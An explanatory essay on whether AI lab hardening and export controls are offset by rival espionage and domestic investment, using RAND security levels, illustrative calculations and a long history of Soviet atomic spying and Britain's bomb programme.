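# Whether tighter security at AI labs and export controls make rivals spy and build more

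## What AI labs protect, how rivals can respond, and how to measure the offset

A few companies, most of them American, build the most advanced AI systems. These companies and the US government try to keep parts of the technology from rival states, especially China, mainly through hardening and export controls. Hardening means making a lab's models, methods or equipment more difficult for outsiders to steal, copy or sabotage. Export controls legally restrict the sale or transfer of certain goods, software or knowledge to certain foreign buyers. The US government applies many of its controls through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence.

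A rival that loses access to technology can spy harder and invest in indigenous development, which means making at home what it used to buy, copy or steal. Both responses recover some of what the protective measure took away, and the share recovered is the offset. If the offset is 10%, tighter security and export controls achieve nearly everything their supporters hope for. At 90%, they mostly redirect the rival's effort, at some expense, and above 100% they leave the rival better off than it would have been without them. States faced the same problem with the atomic bomb, with computers during the Cold War, and later with satellites and supercomputers, so there are past cases to study.

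### What a rival might want

The most valuable single object in an AI lab is the file of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model, though they also need its architecture, its structure before training, which they may be able to work out from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

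The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and their size helps the defender. A lab can keep the file on a few guarded servers, let staff query the model through software without giving them access to the file, and cap the rate at which data leaves the machines. RAND, an American policy research organisation, found its experts split on the cap. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought it useless and damaging.

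Algorithmic insights are harder to protect. These are the techniques and know-how used to build a model, and they are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a compact idea. Experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) said that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Such a leak could matter a great deal, because from 2012 to 2023 better algorithms halved the computing that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival twelve months behind in technique alone would need nearly three times as much computing for the same result.

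However, stealing an insight does not give the thief a working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of answers to improve a model's behaviour. A thief who had learned of it before publication could have used it to improve every language model it trained from then on, but only if it had the chips, data and engineers to train any.

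A lab cannot hide its model's outputs, because it sells them. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, and RAND lists it among the ways to attack a lab. The distiller can pose as an ordinary customer, so the lab's defences resemble fraud control. It can limit the number of queries per account, watch for suspicious patterns and turn customers away.

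The last group of targets belongs to the lab's suppliers. Training an AI model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which firms such as Nvidia design and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures, using machines from a handful of toolmakers such as ASML in the Netherlands. Stealing a chip design does not help much without a factory to make the chips. The rival needs the physical goods in quantity, and the makers would normally be glad to sell them, so governments use export controls. The rival can respond by smuggling, renting computers abroad and slowly building its own chip industry.

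### Five levels of security

"Better security" is a vague term unless it specifies which attackers the security should stop. RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by their people, time and money. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later used the same attacker classes to add a parallel scale for protecting insights, ISL1 to ISL5. The measures below are a small selection from the two lists. Each level includes the measures from all lower levels, and each insight level assumes the matching protections for weights.

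| Level | Attack it should stop | What the attacker has | For weights, for example | Added for insights, for example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for leavers |
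| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Copy-resistant interfaces, two independent layers of defence | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state backing | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers | Soundproof rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
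| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, state backing | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers | No remote work, living quarters on site |

By definition, systems at the lower four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system could thwart most of its attackers' operations. In 2024, RAND judged that no lab could reach SL5 yet because some of the equipment did not exist, and building it would probably take help from the national security agencies.

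These levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed more about the higher ones. Some believed that the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that a lab must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND scored how feasible each attack route was for each class of attacker, but it used a scale of 1 to 5 and assumed the target was an ordinary technology company with minimal security. Nobody has published a table that converts a level such as SL4 into a probability of theft.

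Protecting insights centres on compartmentalisation, which means splitting knowledge up so that no single employee or machine holds all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack routes for insights, compared with 38 in the earlier list for weights. The additions include reading over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation and approaching former employees. At ISL4 and ISL5, the defences begin to change how a lab does research. People who need to combine ideas from several areas may no longer be allowed to hear about them, which slows the lab's own work. The offset leaves out this loss because it counts only what the rival wins back, but anyone deciding whether to tighten security has to consider it too.

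### More spying, or more building at home

According to RAND's attacker classes, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. When a lab moves from SL3 to SL4, its rival must therefore either give up or make the lab one of its few top-priority targets, which may cost a hundred times as much per operation.

The rival can also try more often. Suppose one operation has a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.8² = 36% for two independent operations and 59% for four. Real attempts are not independent, since whatever stopped one team may well stop the next, and an attack that the lab notices shows it where to look. The rival can instead switch targets or methods, going after insights when the weights are out of reach or recruiting an employee when hacking fails. RAND warns that strong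 defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another.

Export controls can also prompt spying, even though they don't change a lab's security. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2016) describes East Germany's theft of Western industrial secrets as largely a response to the Western trade embargo, and reports that the country relied on theft more as the embargo tightened.

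Indigenous development requires new factories and research teams that take years to produce anything, and much of the money may be wasted. But lab security and export controls can't take away an ability that a rival has built for itself. A rival may also choose this course for reasons beyond the lost access. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond. A government that sees a competitor restrict access to its AI labs may worry about the competitor's intentions, and any extra effort prompted by that worry also counts towards the offset.

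### Calculating the offset

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that stealing a lab's weights would save a rival 12 months of work, and that the rival has a 60% chance of succeeding. Its expected saving from theft is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 months. If the lab then tightens its security and the chance drops to 20%, the expected saving falls to 2.4 months, a reduction of 4.8 months.

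The rival then responds by putting more people on the job. This raises its chance of success back to 30%, which is worth 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 months. It also expands its own research and gains another 2 months.

offset = (months regained by extra spying + months regained by extra home investment) ÷ months of expected denial

With these figures, the offset is (1.2 + 2) ÷ 4.8 = 3.2 ÷ 4.8, or about 67%. Hardening still leaves the rival 1.6 months worse off, a third of the 4.8 months it first seemed to achieve.

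The offset can change a great deal with the time period considered. If the defender cares about the next two years, but the rival's new research centres take three to deliver, only the spying counts and the offset falls to 1.2 ÷ 4.8 = 25%. Someone looking back after a decade would count the centres too, so two people who agree on every fact of a case can still report very different offsets.

The value of the secret matters too. Protecting a secret backfires most easily when the secret is small and the rival responds with a large national effort. If theft would save only 6 months, hardening denies the rival 2.4 months and extra spying regains 0.6, so the spying part of the offset is still 25%. But if the rival also gains the same 2 months from investment at home, the total offset is 2.6 ÷ 2.4, or 108%, which means the rival regains more time than hardening denied it.

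These are all averages, and in any single case the rival either gets the file or doesn't. One successful theft from a hardened lab therefore doesn't prove that the hardening was worthless, nor does a year without a known theft prove that it worked.

### What the rival would have done anyway

Attributing a response to a measure requires a baseline, which is what the rival would have done without the measure. This is the hardest number to find. Ambitious states were often already increasing their spending on technology and spying. Suppose in the example the rival's research gained 2 months after the lab tightened security, but 1.5 of those months would have come anyway under an older plan. Only the remaining 0.5 months belongs in the sum, so the offset is 1.7 ÷ 4.8, or 35%, instead of 67%.

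East Germany shows how easily a reaction to export controls can be confused with an older ambition. In the 1970s its leaders decided to make the country a world power in computers, and they funded both microchip production and the infiltration of Western electronics firms. The United States tightened its export rules sharply after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. Counting all East German spying after that date as a reaction to the tighter rules would overstate the reaction, because the count would include spying that came from the older ambition. It is also possible to understate a reaction. If a rival had been about to cut its research because buying abroad was cheaper, then a research budget that merely holds steady after a ban is already a response.

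The baseline also determines the 12 months that the calculation starts from. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight's shelf life, which ranges from weeks to years and depends partly on how soon someone else finds the same thing independently. If a rival was about to discover something anyway, stealing it saves the rival very little time, so preventing the theft causes very little delay.

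One way to approximate a baseline is to compare cases that were alike except for the thing under study. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) collected 164 publicly disclosed incidents of spying on US firms, 80% of which benefited China. After a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years. The natural comparison is with firms that spies targeted without success, such as the paint maker Valspar, where police arrested a technical director before he could deliver the trade secrets he had downloaded. Those firms showed no such fall. If spies had been picking companies already headed for trouble, both groups should have declined.

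That is good evidence about harm to victims, at least in the cases that became public. It is weaker evidence about the thief's gains, which we need to know to measure the offset. Over ten years American exports in the targeted industries fell by 60%, while Chinese exports in the same industries dipped and then recovered, with no net gain. Kao and Tadepalli infer that Chinese firms could not make full use of what they had obtained. Exports are an indirect measure, since a firm can use a stolen process to supply its home market. Still, the finding is a reason not to estimate the rival's saving from the victim's loss.

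### Does theft replace research or feed it?

Economists' standard explanation for why a firm might fail to profit from a stolen secret is that it lacks absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the idea in 1989. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel (2015) explain that research both produces new information and teaches a firm to understand other people's, so a firm that does no research cannot exploit what its competitors know. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) traces this ability largely to related knowledge that the firm already has, starting with basic skills and a shared vocabulary.

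If that is right, theft and home research are complements, and blocking one makes the other less productive. The rival's engineers lose the stolen documents that showed which approaches work, so they get less out of each month in the laboratory. In the running example, suppose this sets the rival's existing research back one month. The net gain from home investment shrinks from 2 months to 1, and the offset falls from 67% to 2.2 ÷ 4.8, or 46%. If the effect were strong enough, the offset could turn negative, meaning that hardening would deny the rival more months of progress than the theft alone provided.

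Stealing and research may instead be substitutes, so that blocking one raises the other. A government that can steal a design has little reason to fund its own research, but starts to fund it when the stealing stops. Critics of export controls usually have this mechanism in mind. However, the gains from substitutes overlap, which reduces the offset. A rival that has already gained 2 months by its own research saves only 10 more by stealing the finished model. Its expected saving after both responses is then 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 months, compared with 5.6 if the two gains are simply added, and the offset is 54%.

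Whether theft substitutes for a rival's own research or complements it depends on what the rival steals. Weights are close to a pure substitute, because the thief can run the model without understanding how it was made. Insights tend to be complements, because a training recipe is useless to someone who cannot train a model. A shortage of chips makes a stolen technique harder to use, but it also makes any technique that saves computing more worth stealing.

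Spying and domestic research can be both substitutes and complements in the same country. Glitz and Meyersson found that spying crowded out ordinary research in East Germany, as one would expect of substitutes. They also found that it raised productivity most in the industries closest to West German standards, which fits complements because engineers there knew enough to use the stolen information. So a rival could respond to a blocked channel by doing much more research at home and get disappointing results from it.

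### What an offset above 100% would look like

Showing that a protective measure backfired takes stronger evidence than is usually offered. A larger research budget or a rise in hacking attempts after a ban shows that the rival reacted, but not what it gained. Even a finished domestic product is weak evidence if it arrived late or if the rival had planned it before the ban.

In the illustrative case, extra spying regains 1.2 of the 4.8 months, so domestic investment would have to gain more than 3.6 months beyond the baseline for the rival to come out ahead. Good evidence of this would be that the rival reached a given capability earlier than it would have with open access, and within the period that mattered. Progress should also be faster in the technologies the measure covered than in similar ones it didn't. The rival's other projects count too, because moving engineers into one field may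 speed it up only by slowing down the field they left.

The best evidence would be the rival's own records of why it moved the money and what it expected to do otherwise, but outsiders seldom see such records. The intelligence database that Glitz and Meyersson used survived the collapse of East Germany only by luck.

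## The atomic bomb: American secrecy, Soviet spying and the British programme, 1940 to 1952

Russia has declassified extensive files on the early years of the Soviet atomic bomb project, and several of the project's physicists gave interviews. These sources show fairly well what Soviet leaders knew about the American and British work, when they learned it and what they did about it. They show less clearly how long the Soviet Union would have needed to build a bomb without spies.

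### How physicists stopped publishing

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split, or fission, released more neutrons, they could split other nuclei in a chain reaction, which might be used to generate electricity or make a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, wanted scientists outside the dictatorships to keep such results from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard suggested this to him.

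Szilard nearly succeeded anyway, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In March 1939, Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris independently found that fission releases neutrons. The French published at once. The Americans sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the editor to hold them. On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled Paris to propose a pact. Journals would accept papers to establish the date of each discovery but would not print them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed to support the plan.

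Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he could tell, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia laboratory. If others published first, his group might lose the funding it needed to develop nuclear power. An American news release had just wrongly credited the Washington group with the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already. On 22 April his group published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5).

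That paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson warned the British government, and German physicists wrote to the war office and the education ministry in Berlin. Within a week the education ministry had formed the Uranium Club, a committee of German scientists to coordinate work on fission, as Plokhy describes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. So a published paper set off the first state programmes, before there was any secrecy for governments to react to.

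Scientists in France, Germany and Britain began to withhold fission results when war broke out in September 1939, but Americans went on publishing. In April 1940 a US government committee declined to impose censorship and suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard persuaded colleagues, one paper at a time, to withhold their work. Louis Turner of Princeton, for example, held back a paper predicting that a reactor could turn the common form of uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that would also undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it.

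Then, on 15 June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process, having missed its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped to settle the argument over secrecy. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun to organise censorship. Around the beginning of June he had argued for it at the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, and had become head of a subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative he wrote to journal editors, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. They agreed, and within weeks his committee was reading American papers on fission and stopping the sensitive ones, without any government involvement. By then physicists could already learn from the journals that one rare form of uranium, uranium-235, was the fissionable one and that each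 fission releases two or three neutrons. The choice of materials for a working reactor, the plutonium route, and the finding that a bomb needs only a small amount of uranium-235 were still unpublished.

### The German mistake about graphite

Withholding one of the results may have kept Germany from building a reactor. Neutrons cause more fissions in natural uranium if they first slow down, so a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Carbon, in the form of graphite, was the obvious candidate. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it extremely small, which meant that graphite would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, who ran the Columbia group's affairs, eventually asked him to keep it secret.

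Later that year German physicists made the same measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs many neutrons. They gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Plokhy's simpler explanation is that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, considered both moderators and chose heavy water because he had no pure graphite. Both accounts may be true, since impurities absorb neutrons, and the Germans would have learned from a published American figure that purer graphite was worth making. But even a working reactor would have left them far from a bomb. In December 1939 Heisenberg calculated that an explosion would take hundreds of tons of nearly pure uranium-235, and by autumn 1941 he no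 longer believed that Germany could finish a bomb before the war ended.

The offset here was close to zero. German physicists thought they already knew the answer, so they had no reason to spy for it or to repeat the work with better graphite. This kind of silence works only while the rival doesn't suspect there is something to look for. It also misled allies, since the French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 favoured heavy water too, and the British followed them in thinking carbon an unlikely choice.

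### Flerov's letter and what Moscow already knew

Soviet physicists had been following the Western journals closely. David Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes in an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (*David Holloway's Interview*, 2018) how much they drew from a 1940 paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham. The paper showed how to calculate a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Peierls had wondered whether to publish it. He and Otto Frisch then used the method in a secret memorandum, which persuaded the British government that a bomb needed kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used the same method in Leningrad and got an answer of ten kilograms.

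A newspaper article prompted the first official Soviet step. On 5 May 1940 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on uranium research at Columbia and how it might affect the war. A Russian historian at Yale sent the clipping to his father, the mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky. Vernadsky lobbied the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which had a commission on uranium by the end of July.

The commission did not lead to a weapons project. Two physicists in Kharkiv, Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, proposed a uranium bomb in October 1940. In February 1941 Maslov appealed to the defence commissar, basing his case on recent research papers, most of them published abroad (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). The Radium Institute rejected the proposals in April, and its director treated any practical use of atomic energy as a distant prospect (Wilson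 Center, 1941, *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*). The work stopped when Germany invaded in June.

Georgy Flerov, a young physicist in military training, had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940, in which a nucleus splits without being struck by a neutron. During the war he noticed that papers on uranium fission had stopped appearing in American, British and German journals, and he concluded that those countries were working on weapons in secret. He sent Igor Kurchatov, his former superior, pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov didn't answer, Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942. He warned that if the West built a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's profile *Georgy Flerov*.

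Flerov's letter would have told Stalin little that his intelligence services didn't know. In September 1941 their London station reported a meeting at which British officials heard that a bomb was possible within two years. Historians differ on whether the report came from Donald Maclean or John Cairncross, both members of the Soviet spy ring known as the Cambridge Five. By October Moscow also had the report of the MAUD Committee, the British physicists' study of how to build a bomb. On 10 March 1942, a month before Flerov wrote, the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria signed a letter summarising this intelligence for Stalin.

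Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, draws on Russian publications and concludes that Flerov's letter decided nothing and was just one more report alongside those from agents. But secrecy did prompt some spying. Leonid Kvasnikov, who was responsible for scientific intelligence, also noticed the missing articles, and he asked Soviet stations in the United States, England, France and Germany to find out where uranium research was going on. Shamberg does not date the request, so it may have come before or after the first report from London. Either way, that report came from a spy the Soviets had recruited in the 1930s.

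### What set the pace of the Soviet project

For almost a year Moscow did nothing with the British material. The German army was approaching the capital, and a weapon that was years away could not help. Soviet leaders also doubted the reports. Shamberg writes that Stalin dismissed the first ones as disinformation meant to divert scarce resources from the front. Beria had similar suspicions, and Holloway says that the Cambridge Five's information struck him as too good to be true.

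The review *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb* disputes this portrait of Beria. It credits him with starting and directing the atomic spying and with first alerting Stalin in early 1942. The letter of 10 March supports the claim about alerting Stalin. Both accounts could be right, since an intelligence chief can order more spying because he distrusts the intelligence he already has.

Stalin approved a small research project on 28 September 1942, after further information had reached him about German work on a bomb. Kurchatov, who became its head, saw the British documents that autumn and reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. *Bomb Geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg) likewise attributes the Kremlin's interest in its own nuclear scientists to the secret reports. So intelligence helped start the project, but did not make it large. In April 1944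 Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. That September he wrote to Beria to plead for more support (Wilson Center, *Pervukhin, Mikhail*). In May 1945 he and Beria asked Stalin for another 400 people.

By then Soviet spies were sending detailed reports from inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. They had told Moscow that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around 10 July 1945. Despite these reports, the Soviet leaders felt no urgency on the eve of the test, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway's book. They did not grasp what the bomb would mean for relations between states.

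The Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August Stalin set up a Special Committee with sweeping powers to build a Soviet bomb, and he told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. The Soviet Union had lost some 26 or 27 million people in the war, yet official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people at work on the project, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

These dates make it hard to blame the crash programme on secrecy. The Americans kept their work secret from 1940, and over the next five years the Soviet Union responded only by setting up one laboratory. It built an industry to make the bomb only after the United States had used one. Stalin feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement, and he would have feared this however the Americans had told him about the bomb.

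Holloway began his book believing, as the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had during the war, that openness could prevent an arms race. He had abandoned that view by the end. He still thinks President Truman should have told Stalin plainly about the bomb at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, because that might have left less bitterness. But Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, so nearly all of the postwar Soviet effort would have happened without American secrecy.

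### What the spies passed on

Spies sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the history of atomic spying. The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who had just graduated from Harvard, independently supplied much of the same information in less detail.

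Soviet physicists learned from the spies' reports about a problem with plutonium that they couldn't yet have discovered themselves. The simplest bomb fires one piece of fissionable metal into another to form a critical mass. This works with uranium-235 but fails with plutonium, whose spontaneous fission releases stray neutrons that start the chain reaction before the pieces are fully together. The Soviet physicists had no plutonium in which to measure this fission. Fuchs reported both the problem and the American solution, called implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it becomes critical. He also sent a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions.

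Other agents spied on production and gave Moscow plant designs from Oak Ridge, where the Americans enriched uranium, as well as information on reactors and 162 micrograms of uranium-235. The US government itself revealed a great deal when it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, a few days after Hiroshima. It did so partly because officials thought the Soviets would soon find out most of the contents anyway. The report left out the sensitive details, but it showed Soviet engineers which problems they would have to solve, and the spies' material filled many of the gaps.

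Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where the information came from, so he presented it as his own suggestions or let them believe that another Soviet team was working on the same problem. His colleagues then tested the ideas, and he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. He wrote to his superiors that the intelligence let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases". Physicists who had calculated a critical mass on their own could see at once how useful the stolen papers were, an example of what Cohen and Levinthal later described as absorptive capacity.

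The stolen design also weakened the effort by General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, to bring the world's uranium under Western control. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. American troops had removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the part of Germany that the Soviets were about to occupy, but Khariton found another 100 tons hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that this find saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The Soviets then sent prospectors across their own territory and eastern Europe, and in 1946 they found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany.

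Early on, the Soviets had mainly low-grade uranium ore. They could use it to breed plutonium in a reactor, but extracting enough uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that Groves's control of ore might have held the Soviets back much longer if they had not had a tested plutonium design to copy. It draws a parallel with AI, where limits on chips and on information may also depend on each other.

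### How much time the spying saved

The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was essentially a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Holloway judges that without intelligence from spies the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, which would mean spying saved them roughly two to three years. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, by US Department of Energy historians (OSTI), puts the saving at 12 to 18 months or more, but it cites Holloway's book for that figure, so the two estimates are not independent.

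Both figures rest on Holloway's judgment rather than a model of the project. He considered how far Soviet physicists had got by 1941, how good the country's chemists and engineers were, and what work the stolen papers let them skip, then judged how long that work would have taken. Part of his evidence that they could have done it themselves is the later Soviet hydrogen bomb, which he says they developed independently.

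The historian Michael Gordin doubts that the spying saved any time. Soviet scientists repeatedly checked everything they received, because it might have been a trap and they had reason to fear execution if the test failed. Gordin thinks this checking may have taken as much time as the spying saved, though he accepts that the spying removed a great deal of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reasonably replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one.

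A better argument for a low estimate is that production often delayed the project more than design did. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947. The date slipped to 1949, and problems at the first plutonium reactor closed it for a year. Information about the bomb's design could not shorten that delay. But the spies also reported on reactors and plutonium, and without their reports the Soviets might have lost time on routes the Americans had already tried.

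If spying saved the Soviet Union between one and three years, secrecy without spying would have delayed its bomb by somewhat longer than that, because agents missed some things and checking their information used up some of the gain. But few aspects of the Manhattan Project stayed secret from the Soviet Union for long, and complete openness would not have produced uranium any sooner. Spying therefore probably cancelled most of the benefit of secrecy. The Soviet industrial effort reduced that benefit by almost nothing, because Stalin would have ordered it even without American secrecy.

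Delaying the Soviet bomb by even two years could have mattered. Stalin backed the North Korean invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he believed his new bomb would deter the Americans from intervening. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that a later Soviet test might have delayed the Korean War, or perhaps prevented it.

### Why security held against Germany and Japan but not against the USSR

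Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but the Americans caught most of its agents quickly. Only rumours of an Allied bomb project reached German and Japanese scientists. In August 1945 the British were holding Heisenberg and other German physicists in a country house with hidden microphones, and the recordings show that he did not at first believe the news of Hiroshima.

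The same guards and rules failed against the Soviet Union because it had sympathisers inside the Manhattan Project. The American Communist Party had thousands of members, many highly educated, and a good number of physicists had belonged to it before the war. According to OSTI's history, hundreds of Americans gave the Soviet Union some kind of secret information. Spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's own staff.

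Security that stops recruiters does little against employees who already want to help the other side. When Soviet intelligence understood how important the project was, it pressed its American stations to recruit sources there. This was the extra effort one would expect from a rival that had been shut out, and the Americans caught much of it. The FBI and the project's security officers noticed approaches to physicists at Berkeley in 1943. They had some of the scientists drafted into the army, which could post them away from sensitive work, and in 1944 they had suspected informants at Berkeley and Chicago dismissed. But Fuchs and Hall were communists who offered their services without being approached. Hall told his contact that the Soviet Union should not have to face blackmail at a peace conference.

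The project also could not be selective in hiring, because it needed the best physicists quickly and many of them sympathised with the Soviet Union, then an ally. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared the job of catching spies. Groves also feared that Congress would discover the project's enormous budget and cut off its funding. After the war he testified that his security staff had concentrated more on leaks and indiscretions than on disloyalty. Compartmentalisation, which kept scientists from seeing the whole project, made gossip less dangerous but could not protect the bomb design from people who worked on it.

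### Britain, the ally cut off in 1946

The United States also kept its atomic knowledge from Britain, which had helped to produce it. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information even with close allies and allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data. In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb. Britain tested it in October 1952, and the two countries agreed to restore cooperation in 1958. The American refusal to share may not fully explain Britain's decision to build a bomb.

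Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the original version of the bill offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the wartime project, went to prison for his part in it. The bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information". Soviet spying thus led the United States to tighten its rules, which affected Britain most.

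British interest in a bomb predates these events. By September 1941 Churchill and his military chiefs had accepted the MAUD Committee's recommendation, which made Britain the first state to decide to build one. Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British were unenthusiastic because they thought they were ahead. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had already advised against leaving the work to the Americans. However much he trusted his neighbour, he wrote, "I am very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". Britain joined the American project in 1943 only after finding that it had neither the steel nor the skilled workers to continue alone.

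The British government was making contingency plans for plutonium by September 1945, eleven months before the Act. That November Churchill, then in opposition, told Parliament he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody contradicted him. *What's the Context?* (2022), an article on the British government's history blog, concludes that the decision of January 1947 formalised what many had assumed since Hiroshima.

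The ministers' reasons support the same conclusion. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, objected to an American monopoly. An official later remembered him saying, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it", though the minutes record his views in calmer language. NATO was still two years off, so Britain had no promise that American bombs would protect it, and shared blueprints would not have provided one. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, kept asking for American cooperation while insisting that Britain should have its own bomb. The organisers of the decisive meeting left out the economic ministers, who knew best that the country couldn't afford one.

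Some evidence does suggest that American restrictions pushed Britain towards building its own bomb. Attlee's government didn't decide to build one until January 1947, when the McMahon Act had overridden the wartime agreements and talks on international control at the United Nations were getting nowhere. After the first Soviet test in 1949, Britain pressed for full collaboration, including on weapons, and there was a small chance of a joint programme until the exposure of Fuchs in February 1950 ended it. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he wondered whether Britain needed to manufacture bombs and thought that it "should have the art rather than the article". He hoped to shame the Americans into giving Britain a fair share of what they had made. With easier access to American weapons, he might have stopped at research. But Cherwell persuaded him to go ahead with production, using much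 the same argument about dependence on the Americans that he had made ten years earlier.

So the Act probably affected the timing and cost of the British bomb more than the decision to build one. It came too late to stop British scientists from bringing home what they had learned at Los Alamos, and American officials knew that this knowledge made Britain the next most likely country to build a bomb. Even so, the United States delayed its ally's bomb, perhaps by years. Britain needed nearly six years from the formal decision to the test. The Soviet Union tested first, after a four-year crash programme that had a stolen design and far more workers.

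The Americans gradually became willing to share again. In 1956 the US Air Force decided to show the Royal Air Force some of its targeting plans, because British bombers were entering service with a few atomic bombs of their own. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the Americans suddenly felt exposed. Brown credits the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, with using that moment to get the exchange of nuclear technology from Eisenhower that Attlee and Churchill had failed to get. By then Britain had been testing its own weapons for five years and was working on a hydrogen bomb.

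## The Western embargo and Soviet technology collection, 1970 to 1985

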